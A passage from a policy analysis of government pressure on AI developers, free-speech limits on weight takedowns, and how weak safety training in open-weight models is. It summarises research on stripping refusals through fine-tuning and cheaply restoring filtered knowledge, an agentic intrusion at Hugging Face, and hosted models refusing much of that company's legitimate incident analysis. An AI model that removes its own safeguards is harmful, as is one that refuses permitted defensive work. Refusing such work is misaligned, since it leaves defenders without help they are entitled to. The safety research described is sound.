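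### An order to take weights down

A takedown order comes after the weights have been public, so the developer has already spoken. If the order also forbids anyone from posting the weights again, it restrains future speech and raises the same problems as a ban before release.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would also have to show that removing a model's weights directly addresses a real harm. That is harder to show for a popular model, because copies would remain elsewhere. But the trial judge in the DeCSS case rejected a similar objection and ordered the program's removal although it had already spread widely, partly because he did not want to reward people for spreading such programs quickly.

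Officials may prefer to press the hosting site privately, but that carries its own legal risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator could not punish the National Rifle Association's advocacy by coercing insurers into dropping the group. A threat against Hugging Face over a model's political content would look similar, unlike a warning about malicious code in the same model.

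### An order to write or alter a model

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple refused, arguing that the Act did not authorize the order and that forcing its engineers to write code would compel them to speak.

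No court ruled on Apple's objections. According to National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), the FBI bought a tool from another company and dropped the case. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, a judge rejected a similar request based on the wording of the Act, not on free-speech grounds. The government also got into that phone without Apple's help, when someone supplied the passcode.

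An order to retrain a model would require more than the order against Apple did. Engineers would have to choose examples of good and bad answers and judge the results, and much of that work is writing. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) bases a free-speech argument on the values that Anthropic trains into Claude and the refusals that result. Those values come from a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) considers such documents the most effective place to influence a model's behaviour, and warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems.

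The government has a good reply to a compelled-speech claim if it wants a version of the model only for its own use. Nobody would take the answers of a model on a classified network as the developer's opinion. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that requiring universities to admit military recruiters or lose federal money did not make their law schools endorse the military's policies. The reply would not work if the government ordered a developer to make its public model defend an official account of a disputed election, because that would come close to dictating a newspaper's editorials.

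Orders to disclose facts are easier to defend, though courts could still strike them down. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI challenged it as compelled speech. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, but Lawfare reported that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

The Apple case is a poor guide to published weights in one respect, because the government can access those weights without anyone's help. In the Apple case, the FBI had to find somebody who could break into the phone, and for several weeks it said that only Apple could help.

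### Foreign models and the TikTok ruling

Americans have a right to receive speech from abroad. The Supreme Court established this in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to return a card to the post office before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from other countries. The right matters for Chinese models because an American who wants to download Kimi K3 can rely on the First Amendment even though its developer cannot. The Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

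In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened the speech of TikTok and its users, then applied intermediate scrutiny. They accepted that Congress had acted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans and found this reason sufficient. They did not overrule the 1965 decision, but the government can now limit an audience's right to receive foreign speech if it has a strong enough reason unrelated to what the speech says.

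Masnick sees officials using nearly identical arguments against Chinese AI. The TikTok ruling supports restricting DeepSeek's own chatbot, which sends users' data to China, much more strongly than it supports banning weights that people run themselves. Evidence of hidden flaws in a model might justify a ban on its weights. A ban based on fear that the model repeats Chinese propaganda would raise the same problem as in the 1965 case, and the Court declined to rest the TikTok decision on that kind of fear.

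### Who could sue, and who would comply

The developer is the obvious plaintiff. American users could claim a right to receive the weights, and a hosting site could claim a right to distribute them, but both would first have to show that the order harmed them personally. If a licensing law gives officials too much discretion, a developer can sue without first applying for a licence and being refused.

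Delay can hurt a developer that decides to fight in court. When xAI challenged a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images of real people, the judge counted a delay of almost three months against the company's request for early relief, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). A start-up may need that long to find a lawyer experienced in export controls and raise the money to pay them.

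Even a developer that sues immediately may wait years for a ruling. Junger filed his case in August 1996 and won his appeal in April 2000, according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. Few people would still want the model after such a delay, and the penalties for publishing in defiance of an order are severe, so a developer's lawyers will usually advise it to comply.

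Companies may also stay quiet to protect their next application. In 1996 the National Research Council reported that encryption vendors felt at the mercy of export officials and had good reason to keep any criticism to themselves. Large AI developers seem to reason similarly. In *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense complains that companies with well over $100 billion in funding comply when they could easily afford to sue, but concedes that they may fear for their survival.

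Individuals brought all three encryption cases. Bernstein and Junger had academic careers that did not depend on selling software, and civil-liberties groups supported their cases. A hobbyist who publishes models might find similar help. A start-up with investors, a payroll and a launch date has more to lose by waiting for a court ruling, and so has more reason to accept the government's terms.

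## Which safety constraints survive the publication of weights

A developer that publishes the weights of a model can try to limit how people use it through the service around the model, the weights themselves or the licence. Limits in the service do not apply to copies run elsewhere. A licence keeps its legal force but cannot stop anyone from running the model. Limits in the weights are part of every copy and last until someone trains them away.

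### Service, weights and licence

A provider that controls the service can undo its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI returned its hosted model GPT-4o to an earlier version after outsiders found that an update had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI could not have taken back.

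The developer of an open model can publish filters along with its weights, but users can leave them switched off. Even Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and has a commercial interest in open release, accepts that it loses such controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is guidance that the safety organisation Concordia AI developed with Z.ai. An earlier framework, for advanced models in general, relied on checking customers' identities, restricting a model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. Tse and colleagues concede that all three depend on an interface that the developer of an open model gives up.

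The licence is a weak constraint too. Forkast reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. Even a stricter licence would not deter people planning a crime.

The only remaining safety constraints are those built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

| Constraint | Where it sits | What happens after publication |
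|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, filters and account bans | Service | They cover only the developer's own servers |
| Patches | Service | They reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal | Service | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | Weights | They stay until someone removes them, which is cheap |
| Missing knowledge | Weights | It takes more work to restore, but a user can also supply it in a prompt |
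| Terms of use | Licence | They influence people who fear a lawsuit |

### Trained refusals

Refusal training usually comes near the end of a model's training, after the model has learned most of what it knows. It changes how the model responds to dangerous questions but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how much of this hostile training it withstands. They often count training steps, in each of which the model processes a small batch of text and its weights are adjusted once. Inventors of a new defence often report that it holds for thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred. An inventor tends to test a defence against the attacks it was built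 for, while outsiders can try others.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran a large test of this kind on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. They tried nine types of tampering on each model and scored from 0 to 1 how willing it was to give useful answers to harmful requests. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that answers harmful requests but has lost much of its ability poses less of a threat. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

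Five of the 21 models had extra defences. The most successful defence was TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to resist it. TAR reduced the worst score for one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. Few developers would accept so small a gain, because the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

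In preliminary tests, safeguards could be removed from models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights about as easily as from the small ones. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its paperwork could remove some of the safeguards without meaning to.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Because refusals are easy to remove, a developer learns little about the danger of an open release by testing the model with its refusals intact. OpenAI ran a more realistic test before publishing GPT-OSS, fine-tuning the model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could train the model further but could not build one like it from scratch.

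Researchers first trained the larger GPT-OSS model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The researchers then used OpenAI's own training methods to produce one version for biology and another for hacking.

The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it now answered questions the original had refused. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3. The hacking version hardly improved, because the original had never refused the hacking tests, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

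OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the hostile versions of GPT-OSS also fell below that threshold.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The result applies only to GPT-OSS, and a stronger model could fail the test.

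### Marginal risk

Wallace and colleagues also concluded that the release's marginal risk, or added harm, would be small, because some other open model already scored about as well as GPT-OSS on most of the biology tests. They had not given the other models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what GPT-OSS added.

This reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail over a series. Suppose each new open model is slightly more helpful to an attacker than the previous one, and each developer compares its model only with the latest rival. Each release then looks harmless, but after ten of them an attacker may have much more help. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

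Tse and colleagues suggest basing the level of scrutiny on how an open model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would get a simplified check. But an open model that only equals a closed one can add a lot of risk, because the closed one comes with monitoring and account bans. Tse and colleagues allow for this by treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

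### Missing knowledge

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most durable safeguard so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They used a list of keywords to find documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

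The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

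Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50, assuming that the attacker already has suitable data.

The main obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge to a model may be finding the material and understanding it well enough to select the right parts. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by using an existing collection of fairly harmless documents that stand in for dangerous ones. That collection and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. The obstacle would stop many amateurs, but probably not a government laboratory that already has the documents.

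Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge when using the model, for example by connecting it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a specific scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood hostile training and supplied documents together.

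O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which a model could read hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from GPT-OSS's training data and roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology performance between GPT-OSS and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Filtering also seems to work better on precise knowledge than on behaviour. For example, removing toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist becoming toxic.

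### The best results of 2026

Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other tasks, and this difference grew with model size.

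Further training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The viral sequences came from a public database, so obtaining the data was no obstacle.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by making the model worse at one subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that trained the model to predict medical text less accurately.

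Glarou and Jaggi then counted how many tokens from medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. With about 1 billion weights, the model that relied on filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, while the one to which they also applied suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest models, with 113 million weights, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. Suppression did little harm to general ability, but it also made the models somewhat worse at biology.

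At six operations per token for each weight, undoing this defence requires:

6 × (1.03 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2.09 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations

One H100 chip can do that in less than a minute. Predicting medical prose is an easier test than answering medical questions, though, and the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one on questions after about 16 million tokens. If the advantage keeps growing with size, suppression could become a serious obstacle for large models. But Kimi K3 has about 2,700 times as many weights as the largest model in this experiment, and the trend could change between those sizes.

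| Defence | Weights in the model | Hostile training it withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other defences added after the main training | Various | Several hundred steps at best |
| Filtering out biological threats | 6.9 billion | Up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
| Filtering out viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |
| Filtering out medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
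| Filtering out and suppressing medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens |

The token counts cannot be compared across experiments, because the researchers used different subjects and different definitions of recovery. But a person with the right data could afford to undo any of these defences.

### The gap in hacking ability

If safeguards in the weights are this weak, the danger of an open model depends mainly on what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking.

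AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range had 32 steps, and AISI estimated a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

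GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was the strongest open model in the tests. On the short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of four months. On the main range it got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

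The models' refusals hardly interfered with the tests. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These figures allow a rough forecast. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Mythos Preview had been the first. An open model of similar ability should then appear at about these times:

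| Gap used | Calculation | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 estimate | April 2026 + 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Estimate for most of 2025 | April 2026 + 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

By the July estimate, such a model should already exist, and there are several candidates. Uren thought Kimi K3, released in July, was a significant advance on the open models that AISI had tested, and by September Hedlin also listed GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leaders. Z.ai was worried enough about misuse of GLM-5.3 to release it in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers could use it on Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights only after further safety tests.

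This evidence does not prove that an open model has matched Mythos Preview. AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3, but by early December there appeared to be no public score that would settle the question. AISI also warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. Progress before April had been steadier, and a sudden advance may take longer to copy. Other estimates suggest that the gap is not widening, at least in general ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put that gap at four to eight months in December 2025, and a report on Hugging Face's autumn 2026 survey put it at two to five months. A company protecting its network should assume that attackers will have an open model as capable as Mythos Preview by early 2027, if they don't already.

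The delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. But closed models are not completely secure then either. Lambert (2026) notes in *6 months to live for open models* that people on Discord gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still offering it only to a small private group. He argues that a leak like this spreads dangerous abilities faster than an open model with over a trillion weights, which is hard to fine-tune. He is right that hosting a model does not guarantee its security, but Anthropic could close the leak once it knew about it.

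### Outside study, privacy and defence

Open weights also make some safety work possible. Researchers who want to know how a model reaches its answers often need to examine its weights and internal activations, which a hosted service does not show them. Open weights also let researchers check a developer's claims independently. O'Brien and colleagues published their models trained on filtered data so that others could study how a lack of knowledge shows up inside a network. Several of the experiments that exposed weak safeguards also depended on open weights.

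Privacy is another benefit, since a hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending its records to anyone. The developer cannot change or withdraw a downloaded copy, so a business can rely on it to behave next year as it does today. Open models are also easier to adapt to languages that large companies neglect.

The clearest example of a benefit for defence is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend.

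According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable to analyse the attack, which involved showing them the attacker's commands and malicious code, but they refused much of the work. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to help establish the order of events, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

The incident does not show that open models are safer in general. The attackers were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and OpenAI had turned off their safeguards to test how well they could hack. Anyone could create a similar attacker by removing the refusals from a capable enough open model, and Uren expects open models to be that capable soon.

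A hosted provider could also solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer requests. That would not help a company that has not applied before an attack, or one that cannot send its data to an outside provider. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

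### Limits on criminals and governments

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without the developer's limits. A criminal who can't remove the model's refusals can download a version from someone who has, and thousands of such versions already exist. The law still applies to whoever misuses the model, but the developer cannot detect the misuse or stop it.

A developer that publishes its weights has no more control over a government than over any other user. If it shares Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, it can prohibit both uses in its licence, but a government can ignore the licence and risk little more than paying damages. The developer can also train the model to refuse such work, but even a small team can usually remove refusals, and a defence ministry has more money, experts and data than the attackers in most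 experiments that have tested this.

Filtering the training data would not help much either. It works best for specialist knowledge that most users never need, such as how to make a virus more infectious. A surveillance agency needs a model that can read messages, match names across records and summarise what it finds. Accountants and hospitals need the same abilities, so a developer cannot remove them without ruining the product. Similarly, autonomous weapons and delivery robots both need software that can recognise objects and plan routes.

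The most durable safeguard is therefore more useful against an amateur asking about biology than against a state that wants to monitor its citizens. It also works the same way whichever state uses the model. A developer that publishes its weights supplies both the Pentagon and the Chinese army, whereas Anthropic could choose to supply the Pentagon and not the Chinese army.

Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee that a developer's restrictions will hold either, since Anthropic's two prohibitions depended on the Pentagon keeping its word. But Anthropic could refuse to sign a new contract without them, and the Pentagon would have needed its help to get a version trained on different terms. A government that has downloaded an open model doesn't need the developer's agreement or technical help, so any limits on using the model for surveillance or weapons have to come from legislatures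 and courts.

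## Whether coercion of one developer sets a precedent for all

Many people who objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic were worried about which company would be next. Their argument has four steps:

1. The government coerces one developer over its terms of use.
2. The powers it uses apply to other developers too.
3. If the coercion succeeds, it becomes easier to use those powers again.
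4. Every developer, including those that publish weights, should therefore expect the same treatment.

Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, addressed the argument to defence contractors such as Boeing, Palantir and Amazon, and called their silence "acquiescence to a precedent that will eventually be used against them". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do. She added that foreign governments might copy the tactic and threaten to blacklist American companies that refused their demands.

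According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defense secretary this power "over all contractors, absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic has an interest in describing the ruling broadly, because the full court is more likely to rehear a case that affects many companies.

A week after the June order against Fable and Mythos, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that they feared the government would go on to restrict or ban open-source AI, deliberately or by accident.

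The second step is sound because the 2018 procurement law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter to any company. The fourth step is weaker because a government that can coerce a developer still needs a reason to. The strength of the third step depends on whether "precedent" means a court ruling that binds later judges, an official practice that other officials can cite, or a signal that changes companies' behaviour before anyone gives them an order.

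### Court rulings

The D.C. Circuit's September decision binds later panels of that court unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Because the 2018 law sends every challenge to that court, the decision in effect applies nationwide. The majority's interpretation is also broad. The law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so as to "deny" its use, and CCIA notes that the majority took "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow". A supplier that openly refuses to permit a particular use could fit that description.

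Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic came from a trial court, so other judges may follow it but don't have to. The next developer to challenge a designation under the 2018 law would also face a binding ruling against it from the D.C. Circuit. It could still argue that its case was different, because the majority relied partly on facts particular to Anthropic, such as Claude's refusal of some tasks for government users. The full court may also reconsider the decision, as Morse expects.

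The other confrontations of 2026 left no ruling that binds anyone else. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department withdrew its order against Fable and Mythos before a judge could rule on it, and the customer that had sued dropped its case. The withdrawal left open whether the government had the power to issue the order. That uncertainty usually helps the government, because an official can send a letter in an evening, and the company must then comply or risk severe penalties until a judge rules.

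| Event in 2026 | Does a ruling bind other developers? | What an official could cite next time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | No | A threat that did not change Anthropic's terms |
| Designation under the older procurement law | No | A defeat in a trial court |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Yes, for now | A designation that survived a challenge |
| Export-control order against Fable and Mythos | No | An order that worked within hours and ended with extra safeguards |
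| Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | No | A request that OpenAI accepted without any order |

### Official practice

Officials can follow one another's example without a court ruling. Before 2026, according to Duffy, the only public use of the 2018 law had been against Acronis AG, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and it affected only contracts with intelligence agencies. The Pentagon had never publicly designated any company under the older law. An official who wants to blacklist an American AI developer can now copy the paperwork from the first case, whereas in 2025 they would have had to explain why nobody had done so before.

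Government control over releases spread faster. In a CNBC report reposted in July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through their Project Glasswing and Daybreak programmes. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but by October Conner was describing a "de facto" licensing system. Between mid-June and early August, the government went from an order against one company to a request to a second, and then to a framework for the leading developers of closed models.

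The government's actions in June and July are the best evidence for the precedent argument, but the reason for them was different. In February it punished Anthropic for permitting too little, whereas in June and July it feared that too many people would get access to models that are good at hacking. The framework also leaves out many developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not, according to the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). A developer whose model is well below the frontier has much less reason to expect a letter from the government.

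Coercion also caused problems for the government. Duffy notes that American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security threat. A senior defence official had complained to Axios that disentangling the military from Anthropic's tools would be painful. Such problems make further coercion less attractive, at least against a supplier the military depends on.

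### How companies and customers reacted

Duffy found that within days of Hegseth's announcement, several agencies had said they would stop using Anthropic's products and several defence contractors had begun moving to other providers. At that point no court had ruled, and the Pentagon had not yet said which law it was relying on.

OpenAI, which had just made its own deal with the Pentagon, said publicly that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Duffy observes that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away. OpenAI's main protection is therefore the kind of refusal that the government had just punished Anthropic for.

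In the summer, OpenAI delayed its newest models while the administration finished the framework. Industry executives told the Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. These companies were responding to what had happened to Anthropic, or at least to what they thought could happen to them.

The briefs that outsiders filed in the D.C. Circuit also suggest that other developers are cautious. Fifteen supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google who signed in a personal capacity. No rival AI developer filed a brief in its own name, though trade associations did. The rivals may have feared the government, or they may not have wanted to help a competitor. Companies were much bolder in July, when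 many signed the open letter against broad limits on open weights, but opposing a policy as a group is safer than defending a single company that the president has attacked.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders see less of a precedent here. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, they argue that most of the dispute was ordinary procurement, in which a customer with unusual needs and a supplier with principles stopped doing business, and that only the Pentagon's "vindictive threats" were out of place. This is a fair account of why the Pentagon switched to OpenAI, but it does not explain why one of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to weapons.

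If the Pentagon never designates another American developer, people will disagree about why. The Anthropic case may have been a one-off quarrel, or every other developer may have accepted the Pentagon's terms, leaving it no reason to punish them.

### Open-weight developers

A developer that only publishes weights has some protection from coercion because it has no federal contract to cancel, it has no service to switch off, and the White House has exempted American open models from its review.

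The cause of the February dispute is absent when a developer has no contract with the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit majority also objected to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, but the Pentagon can itself remove such restrictions from an open-weight model. Schneier and Sanders note that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models by March, and it would gain little by punishing their developers.

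Open-weight models have no service to switch off, but this protects only models that are already public. Open-weight models that are exempt from review at first may also face it later if their abilities increase sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report that draws on the Journal's.

The government can also reach an open-weight developer through its unreleased models, its foreign staff, the sites that host its files and the companies that fund it or rent it computers. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation from early March 2026, Ball pointed out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have barred Nvidia and Amazon from investing in Anthropic as well as supplying it. The government later conceded that it had no power to do this, but investors who saw the threat may still hesitate to fund another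 laboratory.

A small laboratory would also find coercion much harder to fight. Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once, and it still lost in the one where fifteen outside briefs supported it. A group of eight researchers might give in after a phone call from an official, without anyone else hearing about it. Coercion of small developers could therefore be more common than is publicly known, though there is no way to tell.

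The June order is a better guide than the February dispute to what open-weight developers should expect. Commerce stopped two models because of what they could do, without a hearing or a public rule, and it could send the same kind of letter to a laboratory about to publish a comparable model. The February dispute has little bearing on such developers, because the government wanted permission that they have usually given already.

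### Open weights as insurance

Ball, who had worked on President Trump's AI Action Plan, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the blacklisting. Nathan Lambert, who was then building open models at the Allen Institute for AI, interviewed him as news broke that the Pentagon had made the designation official. Ball expected Americans to come to rely on AI to speak, work and challenge people in power. He also expected the government to want control over it, partly for legitimate security reasons and partly to protect its own position. He thought this conflict would last for decades, and that people needed open weights as "an insurance policy" because they could keep using and building on them if the government won control of the closed models.

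Ball also thought that the blacklisting would increase demand for open models. Foreign officials had already told him they feared that an American president angry with, say, Brazil might switch off public services that ran on American closed models. American companies now had a similar worry, because the government can regulate the commercial relationship between an AI provider and its customers. Ball joked that people who cared only about open source should hope for a broad designation, but added that they shouldn't actually hope for it.

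Neither man knew who would pay for the models. Companies sometimes give away one product to sell more of another, as a chipmaker might give away software that needs its chips. Lambert doubted any company would do this with a product that might eventually cost close to a trillion dollars to develop. His institute's budget of about $100 million was enough to train decent models, but he could already see them falling behind. He thought the money might have to come from a billionaire or a consortium of mid-sized technology companies. Ball suggested sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, although he disliked the idea of a global consortium building AI, which he called a "socialist outcome". He was optimistic about open models in the long run but "fairly bearish" about the next five years.

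Lambert also pointed out that a very large model is of little use without the software and hardware to run it. He put the cost of running one with two trillion weights at about $100,000 a day, though that figure was for a big service with many users, and a single company could manage with far less hardware. Even so, open weights are clearly worth more as insurance to a business with engineers and a computing budget than to an ordinary citizen.

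By December the doubt about funding looked somewhat weaker. Four American companies had released notable open models in two months: Reflection's Beam, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon's Ergo. Nvidia sells chips and had put about $800 million into Reflection, while Amazon sells cloud computing and has its own chips, so both had the kind of business reason that Lambert had doubted would be enough. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) called Amazon's move a surprise and said the crucial question was whether such models make money. Ergo's licence requires some companies that profit from the model to share their revenue with Amazon. If this revenue is too low, Amazon may not publish a successor.

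Ball was right that demand would grow, but he attributed it to fear of Washington, and the reason is probably different. Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model they can control, and that they worry about depending on China. Some customers may also fear Washington. The new American models give only partial protection from the government. Amazon and Nvidia both do business with the military, and a revenue-sharing licence creates the kind of commercial relationship that Ball said the government could regulate. Users can count only on the copies they have already downloaded, which will become less useful as newer models appear.

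Relying on open models as insurance also has a drawback for people who worry about government use of AI. Lambert began the conversation by raising the fear that the Pentagon could take an open model and use it for any purpose. An employee or a company that objects to mass surveillance cannot refuse to supply a model that the military already has.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon, because OpenAI signed a contract within hours. But it did delay the military, force a public argument and lead to two court cases, none of which would have happened if the Pentagon had quietly downloaded an open-weight model. Schneier and Sanders conclude that Congress should restrict military uses of AI that people find unacceptable, and that the public should not rely on companies to do so. They are right that Congress should decide, but until it acts, a supplier's refusal is one of the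 few obstacles to those uses, and releasing open weights removes it.

### Lambert's prediction

On 12 July 2026, just after the government restricted closed models, Lambert used the precedent argument to predict that it would restrict open ones next. He wrote that the most likely action was to "ban or indefinitely delay" any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this within six months, by 12 January 2027.

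Lambert had several reasons. He expected an open model to match Mythos soon, and he thought officials who had become used to blocking models out of fear would find it hard to stop. He also thought that closed-model companies had better lobbyists and that no big company spoke up for open models. White House officials were reportedly discussing an executive order on open models. Lambert thought it would probably cover only Chinese models and government use, but he called this "how the dominoes start to fall".

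The months that followed have mostly gone against him:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Axios reports that Kimi K3 has revived an effort within the administration to ban foreign open models in practice |
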